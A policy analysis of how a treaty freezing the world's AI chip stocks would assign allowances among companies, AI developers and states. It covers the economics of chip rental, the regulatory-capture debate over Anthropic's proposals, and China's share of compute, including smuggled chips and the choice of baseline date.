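Companies can also pledge chips as collateral for a loan. The borrower still owns the chips and would receive the allowance, but if it defaults, the lender can take the chips. If the allowance stays with the borrower, the lender can sell the chips only to someone with unused allowance. Chips would then be poor collateral, and companies that rely on borrowing would find it harder to finance even the replacements a freeze permits. If the allowance moves with the chips, they keep their value as collateral, but a competitor could expand by buying them from the lender.

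When a data center is leased, one company can own the building, another can own the chips, and a third can use them. At Stargate Abilene, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own or co-own the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI assigns the compute to Oracle, but an official working from property records would find Crusoe and Blue Owl.

Hyperscalers also rent chips from others. One customer, almost certainly Microsoft, provided 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. If revenue is roughly proportional to compute, Microsoft was renting about 380,000 H100e of CoreWeave's year-end fleet. Microsoft's total of 3.5 million excludes this capacity. If a treaty froze stocks by ownership, CoreWeave would keep the allowance when the lease ended, and Microsoft could not buy chips to replace the lost capacity.

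### The other owners

The remaining 29% of the world's AI compute comes to almost 6 million H100e. Chinese customers own about 1 million of these, not counting smuggled chips. CoreWeave has about 850,000. SpaceX, which acquired xAI, has about 550,000, nearly all of them at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2.

No detailed breakdown exists for the remaining H100e, about 3.4 million or a sixth of the world total. Neoclouds may own most of it. Epoch AI names Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the larger ones and thinks there are at least dozens more. Other owners include scientific laboratories and companies that buy chips for their own use, such as Tesla, which reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025. Some of these chips are probably no longer with their recorded owners, because Epoch AI believes most chips smuggled into China passed through server assemblers and small Asian cloud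 companies.

This group also includes most of what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", projects that governments outside the United States support to build national capacity. These projects provided about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies own most of them, so company allowances would go to the operators, and the governments that supported the projects would receive nothing directly.

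### Allowances for companies or for states

A treaty could set a limit for each company, or it could set a total for each state and let the government divide that total among companies. Google's holding shows why this choice matters.

Suppose the treaty counts chips by owner and freezes the world total at the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. American companies hold 16 million of these: about 14.2 million at the hyperscalers, 1.4 million at CoreWeave and SpaceX, and an assumed 0.4 million at smaller firms. If the treaty limits each company to its own holding, Google is allowed to keep 5 million H100e permanently, and newcomers get none unless the treaty also creates a reserve or lets companies trade allowances.

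If the treaty instead gives the United States 16 million H100e, Google's allowance depends on American policy:

| Rule | Google's allowance (million H100e) | Google's share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty freezes each company | 5.0 | 25% |
| The US government freezes each company | 5.0 | 25% |
| The government takes 20% from every company | 4.0 | 20% |
| The government sets a ceiling of 3 million per company | 3.0 | 15% |
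| The government auctions all allowances and Google wins 40% | 6.4 | 32% |

Taking 20% from every company would free 3.2 million H100e, almost four times what CoreWeave owns, for universities, new companies or the government. Under the ceiling, Google would lose 2 million and Microsoft about half a million, and smaller American companies could use that amount instead. An auction could leave Google with more than it has today, but Google would have to pay for permission to use chips it already owns.

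The United States keeps 80% of the world's permitted compute in all five cases, but a foreign government might still prefer one rule over another because of how much compute a single American organisation could control. Under a state allowance, the US government could assign all 16 million H100e to one national project, which would then have more than three times as much compute as Google has now. Company limits would prevent this, provided the treaty also restricted how much companies could pool. China could therefore have a reason to ask for company limits, even though they would protect Google's position.

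Google would probably also favour company limits in the treaty, because a later American government could not then cut Google's allowance in favour of competitors without renegotiating with other countries. Startups would have the opposite interest, since they own few chips and could gain from redistribution within the United States. A state allowance would give the US government more freedom but also expose it to more lobbying, because every H100e it gave to one company would have to come from another.

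Company limits would also make mergers a way to expand. If Google bought CoreWeave and kept both allowances, its total would rise to about 5.85 million H100e even though no new chips had been made. Under a ceiling of 3 million, Google would instead have an incentive to split off its cloud business as a separate company with its own ceiling. The treaty, or the national law implementing it, would need rules for both mergers and splits.

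Giving allowances to countries rather than companies creates another problem if the treaty counts chips by host country. If 10% of Google's 5 million chips were in data centres abroad, the US government could distribute allowances for only 4.5 million of them, and Google would depend on foreign governments for the rest. If Google had its own allowance, it could move chips between countries, unless those countries also had limits.

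Google's allowance would also depend on the baseline date and on whether the treaty counted chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2024, about 20% of the world total. A baseline set then would have allowed it just over a quarter of what it owned a year later. Of the 5 million H100e it owned at the end of 2025, only about 3.4 million were running. If the treaty counted only installed chips, Google would have to leave more than 1.5 million H100e unused. Meta would lose a slightly smaller share, because about 74% of its compute was running, compared with 69% of Google's.

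Google's share of the world total thus rose by about five percentage points during 2025. If it was still rising, a freeze at 25% would stop Google from gaining more share but protect it from any competitor that was growing faster. Oracle's capital spending roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025, to about $35 billion, but a freeze at the end of 2025 would fix its allowance at about a fifth of Google's. A limit on each company would then hurt Oracle more than a state allowance under which it could bid for part of Google's capacity.

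## AI developers that rent their chips

OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable AI models, but according to Epoch AI, virtually all the chips they use belong to the cloud companies they rent from. A baseline set by ownership at the end of 2025 would therefore have given both developers an allowance close to zero, while the cloud companies' allowances would have included every chip they rented out.

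### What the five largest developers use

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
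| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI probably used the most, but DeepMind's range is wide enough that it could have used more. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta's lab are uncertain mostly because we don't know how their parent companies divide their chips. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also sells access to DeepMind's models. SpaceXAI's range is narrow because nearly all its chips were in the two Colossus data centres.

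The OpenAI figure is based on the power capacity the company disclosed, and its spending supports the estimate. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud compute in 2025, which Epoch AI converts into 1.64 million H100e at the rental prices of the time.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. The estimate that it had about 1.4 GW comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors, and may be biased. Anthropic's reported cloud bill of $6.8 billion was 42% of OpenAI's, although by the memo's figures it had about three-quarters as much power. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less per chip. Known sites make the total plausible. One Amazon campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100e for Anthropic, and another in Mississippi, with about 200,000, probably serves it too.

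The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic also differ in what they include. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, because OpenAI didn't pay for them. It includes the corresponding chips for Anthropic, roughly 10% of its total, because Anthropic paid for those. OpenAI received 20% of Microsoft's revenue from these services until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026. A treaty that counted chips by user would need a rule that didn't depend on such contracts.

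### Landlords, tenants and new owners

Several of these companies rent chips to their competitors. OpenAI added Google as a supplier in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI. Meta has signed deals with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google also supplies Anthropic, so it has contracts to rent chips to three of the four other developers in the table.

SpaceX, which had mainly used its chips itself, now also rents them to other companies. It agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Google also rents capacity from SpaceX. If a baseline counted chips by user, Colossus 1 would have added about 300,000 H100e to SpaceXAI's allowance at the end of 2025, but to Anthropic's a year later.

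OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in owning chips, and Epoch AI reported early in 2026 that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs that year. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) describes both developers as still renting most of their compute. If the baseline were set at the end of 2026, Anthropic could therefore receive a substantial allowance as an owner, but would still depend on other companies for most of its chips.

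### Room to grow under a frozen total

Under a freeze on the world's chips, any one developer could still grow by renting or buying chips that someone else had been using. The five developers used about 6.1 million H100e between them. The amount left for everyone else depends on whether the world total includes chips that vendors have sold but owners have not yet installed.

| World total, end of 2025 | Share used by the five | Used by others or idle (million H100e) | Maximum growth of the five |
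|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million sold | 31% | 13.9 | 3.3-fold |
| 16 million running | 38% | 9.9 | 2.6-fold |
| 12 million running | 51% | 5.9 | 2.0-fold |

The two lower totals assume that installation takes one or two quarters. The five developers' combined use would be 4.3 million if every estimate were at the bottom of its range and 8.8 million if every estimate were at the top, though the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction.

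The last column assumes that the five take every chip from everyone else, which they could not do. Chinese customers own about 1 million H100e and would be very unlikely to give them to American developers. Other chips run less prominent language models, image and video generators, or biology and robotics research. Many also run the systems that select posts and advertisements on social media. Epoch AI thinks such systems could bring Meta tens of billions of dollars a year, so Meta would not give up those chips cheaply. Long-term contracts cover much of the remaining cloud capacity, although a developer with enough money can buy out another user. If the five acquired half of the 13.9 million H100e, their compute would slightly more than double.

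Google and Meta could also expand their labs without buying or renting more chips. Google owned 5 million H100e, 3.2 times what DeepMind used, and Meta owned 2.3 times what its lab used. But some of Google's other chips serve Anthropic, so DeepMind could expand partly by taking chips from a competitor. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company whose chips they could use. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, so it could move chips to research, but its customers provide much of the money for the rent.

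Even a threefold increase is small by recent standards. OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in two years, or about fourfold a year. At that pace, the five developers would be using all 20 million H100e in about ten months. OpenAI forecast a 2027 capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts. If that means 12 GW, as Epoch AI supposes for illustration, OpenAI alone would need at least 40% of a world total frozen at 30 GW.

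Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic already had less and less room to grow, even without a treaty, because they were adding compute faster than the industry. In its example, two developers together have 20% of the world's compute. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third annually, doubling in about two and a half years and reaching about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only about as fast as the industry made chips. To keep quadrupling their compute, they would need the world's spending on AI infrastructure, already near $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

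The argument rests on a short record, which Epoch AI warns against treating as a stable trend. The direction of change is easier to defend than its timing. Anthropic's compute rose from an estimated 209,000 H100e to 1.19 million during 2025, nearly sixfold, while the world's stock tripled. The company's annualized revenue then grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it could afford to bid for more. *Compute Forecast*, an older report from the AI Futures Project, also predicted that use would concentrate in a few leading developers.

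A later baseline would let these developers grow by a smaller multiple, but to a much higher total. If the five quadruple their compute in 2026 while the world total triples, their share rises from 31% to 41%. A freeze at that point would let them grow at most 2.4-fold, compared with 3.3-fold under a freeze a year earlier, but the ceiling would be 60 million H100e instead of 20 million.

### Who collects the gain from scarcity

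When the supply of chips is fixed and demand keeps rising, tenants bid against each other and rents go up. The owner's costs stay the same, so the increase is a gain from scarcity alone. The hourly rent for a chip rose about 30% in early 2026, even though supply was growing. Epoch AI considers demand from OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause, and suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium for Colossus.

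The lease determines whether the owner or the tenant gets this gain. Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100e for $2 an hour each, or $1.75 billion a year. That rate is close to the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. A treaty then freezes the world's stock of chips, and a year later the market rent reaches $4 an hour and stays there.

| Lease | Rent in year 1 | Rent in each of years 2–5 | Who gains $7 billion over the five years |
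|---|---|---|---|
| Five years at a fixed price | $1.75 billion | $1.75 billion | Tenant |
| One year, renewed at the market price | $1.75 billion | $3.5 billion | Owner |

Under the long lease, the developer pays half what its competitors pay for chips. If the contract allows subletting, it can rent the chips out at the higher price and keep the difference. But the advantage ends with the lease, and in year six the owner can charge $4 in both cases.

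OpenAI reportedly rents mostly through long-term contracts, so a freeze might help it at first, though it would still pay the new price for any capacity it added. Once its leases ran out, each $1 rise in the hourly rent per H100e would cost it about $15 billion a year on the 1.74 million H100e it used at the end of 2025. That is nearly as much as its cloud bill for 2025. Across 20 million H100e, the same rise would be worth $175 billion a year. The five hyperscalers own 71% of the chips and would gain about $124 billion of that, partly as rent and partly as the higher value of chips they use themselves.

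Developers that rent their chips would be in a stronger position if the treaty gave allowances to users. A cloud company could not easily replace OpenAI, because the new customer would need unused allowance. OpenAI could take its allowance elsewhere when the lease ended, so cloud companies would have to compete for it. The right to use chips would then be scarcer than the chips, and more of the gain would go to the developers.

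A freeze by ownership would raise the price of short leases, much as free permits in the European Union's carbon market raised the price of electricity. Since 2005, power companies have needed a permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Governments at first gave them most of these permits for free. But a company that used a permit could no longer sell it, so it counted the permit's market value as a cost when it set its electricity price. *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen, 2006) estimated that power companies in Germany and the Netherlands passed on between 60% and 100% of these costs.

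For a plant that emits one tonne per megawatt-hour, a permit price of €20 would raise the price of electricity by €12–20 per megawatt-hour. Customers pay this increase even though the company got the permit for free. In 2013, the EU began making most power companies buy their permits at auction, so that much of the gain goes to governments instead of the companies. Treaty parties could auction chip allowances for the same reason.

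A chip owner with a free allowance resembles the power company, with developers on short leases as its customers. But the carbon figures don't show how far rents would rise, because power companies could burn cleaner fuel when permits became expensive, while a developer short of chips could only make its software more efficient or do less. Demand for compute has also been growing much faster than demand for electricity.

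### The charge of regulatory capture

Limits can be this valuable to some companies, so critics have asked whether leading developers want them for that reason. That would be regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, for example by keeping out competitors. In November 2026, David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of doing this.

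In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, describes them as rules for companies at or near the frontier. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block a release or a training run, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to employees'. A significantly more capable model could not help improve its successor until after a waiting period. Developers would also have to halt at certain capability levels if their safety measures had not kept up.

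*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sacks objected to the cost of the requirements, calling them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", particularly when a company has only one family of models. A $10 million evaluation is trivial for a developer with $30 billion in revenue but ruinous for one with $20 million. He also argued that the rules would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses use.

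A higher threshold would answer much of this objection. In October, Sacks criticised a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written, which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* cites his estimate that leading models use about 100 times as many. If an H100 averages a quarter of its rated 8-bit speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs roughly $11 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. At 10²⁷, the cost would be about $1.1 billion, and very few companies could reach the threshold. Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if it covered only true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

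Suspicion of Amodei's position extends beyond opponents of regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race is dangerous, but points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning. A slowdown can preserve a lead even if the person proposing it sincerely fears the technology.

But parts of the plan would badly hurt a leading developer. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the company in front would lose much of its head start if it had to wait that long before using its best model for research. The plan also lets states pass stricter laws, and compliance would not shield a developer from lawsuits, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company writing rules for its own protection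 would more likely ask for a single federal standard and immunity.

Anthropic's own conduct is harder to interpret. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks but adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. Perhaps it wants its competitors held back too, or fears that a longer wait would give the lead to a less careful company. Either motive would lead it to ask for a law. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies more generally that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

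None of the five principles limits how many chips a company may hold. But Sacks has extended the charge to chips. In March, he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to sell chips anywhere in the world, according to MRC Free Speech America's *David Sacks Calls Out Anthropic's Regulatory Plot* (2026). Amodei does favour tighter export controls on China. Those could benefit Anthropic, because chips that China can't buy are available to the American companies it rents from. A worldwide freeze would instead make chips scarcer for Anthropic.

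The charge of self-interest is therefore weak against Anthropic and OpenAI if the treaty freezes chip stocks by owner. The allowances would go to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other owners, several of which develop competing models and could raise rents or decline to renew leases. Google would benefit most clearly, because it owns the largest stock of chips and has its own frontier developer.

A freeze could still leave established developers with fewer competitors, even if higher rents made them poorer. If rents doubled, Anthropic could pay for chips out of its revenue, while a startup might have to give up training large models. Long leases would further help established developers, as would owning chips bought before the baseline date, which would include Anthropic's TPU purchases.

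## China

A freeze matters most to parties that are behind and hope to catch up, and China is the largest of these. Published estimates by serious researchers put its share of the world's AI compute at about 5%, 11% or 15%. The researchers counted different chips, in different units and at different times.

### Why the published shares differ

Suppose a treaty fixes the world total at the 20 million H100e that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 and gives each country a percentage of it. China's allowance then depends heavily on which estimate the negotiators use:

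| China's share | What the estimate covers | China's allowance (million H100e) | American H100e for each Chinese one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Chips that Chinese customers own, in H100e, end of 2025 | 1.0 | 16 |
| 10% | Chips located in China, in H100e, added since 2022 | 2.0 | 7 |
| 11.5% | Chips that Chinese customers own, in gigawatts | 2.3 | 6–7 |
| 15% | Large systems located in China, in 16-bit speed, March 2025 | 3.0 | 5 |
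| 15% | Forecast for 2031, in gigawatts | 3.0 | just under 5 |

The two figures of 15% are unrelated. The first comes from Pilz and colleagues and the second from Europe 2031.

Chinese-owned chips supply 5% of the world's AI computing capacity but draw 11.5% of the power, so on these figures they use about 2.5 times as much power per H100e as everyone else's. Europe 2031 attributes the difference to Chinese hardware, which needs more electricity for the same work, but much of the inefficient hardware is American. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts Chinese purchases of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened for export, at about 1.5 million. At 400 watts each, these chips draw 0.6 GW and supply only 224,000 H100e. If the world's AI chips draw about 13.5 GW, not counting cooling and other equipment, the H20s account for nearly two-fifths of China's 11.5%.

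If the United States allowed the sale, a limit in gigawatts would let China replace those H20s with about 850,000 H200s, a newer version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed and power draw. China would gain about 630,000 H100e without using more electricity.

China's share of the world's AI chips is 5% by owner and about 10% by location. Most of the difference seems to come from chips that the ownership figure leaves out. Epoch AI counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips under China, and it lists smuggled chips separately. Adding its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and about 200,000 from smaller Chinese designers brings the total to almost 1.9 million, or about 9%. The remaining difference may be because the location estimate, which is based on customs data, is more recent.

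The older 15% figure is based on the least complete data, because Pilz and colleagues found only about 2% of the chips Nvidia made for China. According to a reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article, a speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would equal 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit speed, as Chinese statistics usually do, but 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit speed. A Chinese declaration in petaflops would therefore be of little use unless it specified the number format.

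### How many chips smugglers have brought in

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from both ends of the trade. One method starts from cases of chips leaving legal supply chains, as alleged in indictments and press investigations. These cases total about 282,000 H100e, most of it from two of them. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in hardware, about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing chips would come to about 111,000 H100e.

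Some of these chips may never have reached China, and other smugglers have presumably gone undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators detect between 10% and 80% of smuggling, with a median of 25%. The result depends largely on this assumption. If 150,000 of the alleged H100e reached China, the total would be 600,000 at a detection rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and fewer than 190,000 at 80%.

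The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100e, and combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000, mainly because Epoch AI assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent, faster models. The estimates broadly agree, but they aren't independent, because both draw on earlier work at CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, so Malaysia alone could account for more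 than a quarter of Epoch AI's median.

### Whether to declare them

Suppose the baseline relies on declarations, and China has 1 million H100e from official purchases and Huawei, plus the 660,000 smuggled. If China declared everything, its allowance would be 1.66 million, and it could replace the smuggled chips as they wear out. But it would be admitting that its companies violated American export controls to get them. Selling such chips isn't illegal in China, so the legal risk would fall mainly on the middlemen abroad, whom American prosecutors might trace through serial numbers. The United States could also respond with tighter controls.

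If China hid the smuggled chips, its allowance would be 1 million, 40% lower than if it declared them. The reduction would be 22% with Epoch AI's low estimate of smuggling and 62% with the high estimate. China would still have the chips, but using them would violate the treaty as well as American law. It could not openly replace them, and their discovery might end the agreement.

China could also declare more chips than it has. A claim of 1.5 million smuggled H100e would fall within Epoch AI's range, so outside estimates could not disprove it. Inspectors would have to see the chips to verify the claim, so China would have to open data centres it has good reason to keep closed.

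An amnesty would make an honest declaration easier, but the United States would have to accept that China had gained about 3% of the world's permitted compute by evading US controls. The host rule avoids some of this difficulty because inspectors would count the chips in a building without asking how they got there. Under the owner rule, a cloud company elsewhere in Asia might still claim formal ownership of the same chips.

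### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies also rent American chips in foreign data centres, which American rules generally allowed until November 2026. These chips count toward China only under the user rule. ChinaTalk's estimate, which covers all of China's sources of compute, has its widest uncertainty here and in smuggling:

| Source | Median (million H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
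| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chips designed in China | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

ChinaTalk estimated the number of rented chips by adding up known and reported clusters, then multiplying the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia.

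The total of 2.8 million H100e would give China 14% of the world's compute under the user rule. In a companion analysis for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino started instead from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and reached the same total. He described this method as less precise and warned that both estimates might be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Chips rented in distant data centres seem useful to Chinese developers for large training runs, because most of the traffic in training is between chips in the same cluster, so the distance to the developer matters little. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and the data centre. A reader of the article suggested that Chinese rules on exporting user data were the larger obstacle. There is also some evidence that such training happens. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales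 to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China.

The United States has now restricted this route. Since 19 November 2026, advanced American chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Most exports of such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need one, although companies with American parents are exempt. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rules to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, Technopolis News reports. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, so the loss would equal 10–14% of a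 year's data-centre revenue at that rate.

The new rule makes the baseline date decisive for a treaty that counts chips by user. At the end of 2025, rented chips made up more than a third of the compute available to China. If the baseline is set after the leases end, an American regulation will have removed that part of China's allowance. If it is set earlier, China would keep the allowance and could use it for chips at home. The rule might also make it easier to count chips by user, since data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies must now identify their end users (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*).

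### Huawei's output

China's ability to grow without American chips depends mostly on Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's. Its central case assumes that Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, while Nvidia makes 4.5 million in 2025 and increases production by half each year. Because Huawei's chips are also much slower, their total computing power would be less than 3% of that of Nvidia's chips, falling to 1% by 2027. Doubling Huawei's production would raise the share to 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

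In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 if China cannot get foreign memory. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips mounted beside the processor, and the United States has restricted exports of this memory to China since December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that in 2025 Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside its chips, but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000–300,000 chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese memory production to grow fast enough for Huawei to catch up by 2030.

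H100e may also overstate what Huawei's chips can do. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 Ascend 910Cs as 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 each, based on their rated speed. Researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire. At that rate, the 650,000 chips would perform as well as 390,000 H100s, but a treaty using rated speeds would still count them as 499,000.

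### The H200 licences

For most of 2026, American chips seemed likely to add far more to China's stock than Huawei could. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds through a tariff. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029.

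Washington had licensed more buyers of Nvidia's H200 chips by July, but deliveries remained negligible, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). Beijing was approving imports case by case. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence reportedly allowed up to 100,000, but James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that most had to stay outside the mainland. They were supposed to go to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them, as Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes.

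On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China. Nvidia assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China in its forecast for the next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August are less than 1% of the 3 million in McGuire's scenario. They add about 2% to what Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025.

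Beijing's reluctance to buy has two competing explanations. McGuire thought China had refused the H20 mainly as a bargaining tactic, to get permission to buy better chips. But China also turned down most of the better chips once they were on offer. According to Technopolis News, Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry, and the later refusals fit that view. China could still have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States has not agreed to let it buy.

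### The baseline date

China's share of owned compute has been falling, and Huawei's output suggests it will keep falling. If the world stock doubles from 20 million to 40 million H100e during 2026, Huawei will contribute less than 0.8 million of the increase, since it makes less than 4% of Nvidia's output and Nvidia supplies only part of the market. Chinese customers would then own at most about 1.8 million H100e, or 4.5% of the total, not counting smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese designers. A baseline at the end of 2026 would give China a smaller share than one at the end of 2025, but up to 80% more compute.

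If Nvidia had delivered 3 million H200s during the year, China would have ended it with 4.8 million H100e, or 12% of the same total. American licensing and Chinese import policy can therefore change China's allowance more than a year of Huawei's production can. Once negotiators began discussing a baseline date, the United States would have a reason to withhold exports until after it, and China to accept every chip on offer, even if Huawei lost sales.

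China might also ask for a baseline date before October 2022, when American controls on AI chips began. To benefit, it would need its share at that time applied to today's total, because the roughly 200,000 A100 chips it had legally bought by then equal only 62,000 H100e. McGuire reports that China then provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. Revenue isn't the same as compute, but that percentage of today's 20 million H100e would be 4–5 million.

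### The ratio and the gap

China's objection to a freeze is that China would be agreeing to make permanent a disadvantage that American export controls helped produce. With the customs-based shares of 72% and 10%, the United States has 14.4 million of the 20 million H100e and China has 2 million, a ratio of about 7 to 1. Without a treaty, the United States can relax its controls, and China may eventually make up for them with its own chips.

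Without a freeze, however, the absolute gap would grow very quickly. Suppose the American stock grows 2.5-fold a year for two years after 2025, the recent growth rate of quarterly chip sales:

| Case | United States (million H100e) | China (million H100e) | Ratio | Gap (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at the end of 2025 | 14.4 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 12.4 |
| China grows 2-fold a year | 90 | 8.0 | 11.3 | 82 |
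| China grows 2.5-fold a year | 90 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 77.5 |
| China grows 3.5-fold a year | 90 | 24.5 | 3.7 | 65.5 |

Without a freeze, the absolute gap grows more than fivefold in all three cases, even the one in which China halves the ratio. If China's stock could keep growing 3.5-fold a year and the US stock 2.5-fold, the gap would widen for almost five years, and China would draw level after about six. In that case, a freeze would stop the gap from widening but also stop China from catching up.

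Which matters more depends partly on what China fears. If a much larger American stock could produce a decisive military or economic advantage, capping the gap at 12.4 million is valuable to China. China's two million H100e is also more than the 1.74 million that OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so under a freeze China could in principle support a leading developer of that size. It would have to pool chips now spread among many companies, and some are too slow or old to be much use in a large training run.

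The growth rate is harder to determine. Huawei's output, the end of H200 sales and the new limits on renting all suggest the slower case, in which a freeze would help China on both measures. Investment and revenue also suggest slower growth. When McGuire wrote, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, and Goldman Sachs expected the ratio to reach nine to one by 2027. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

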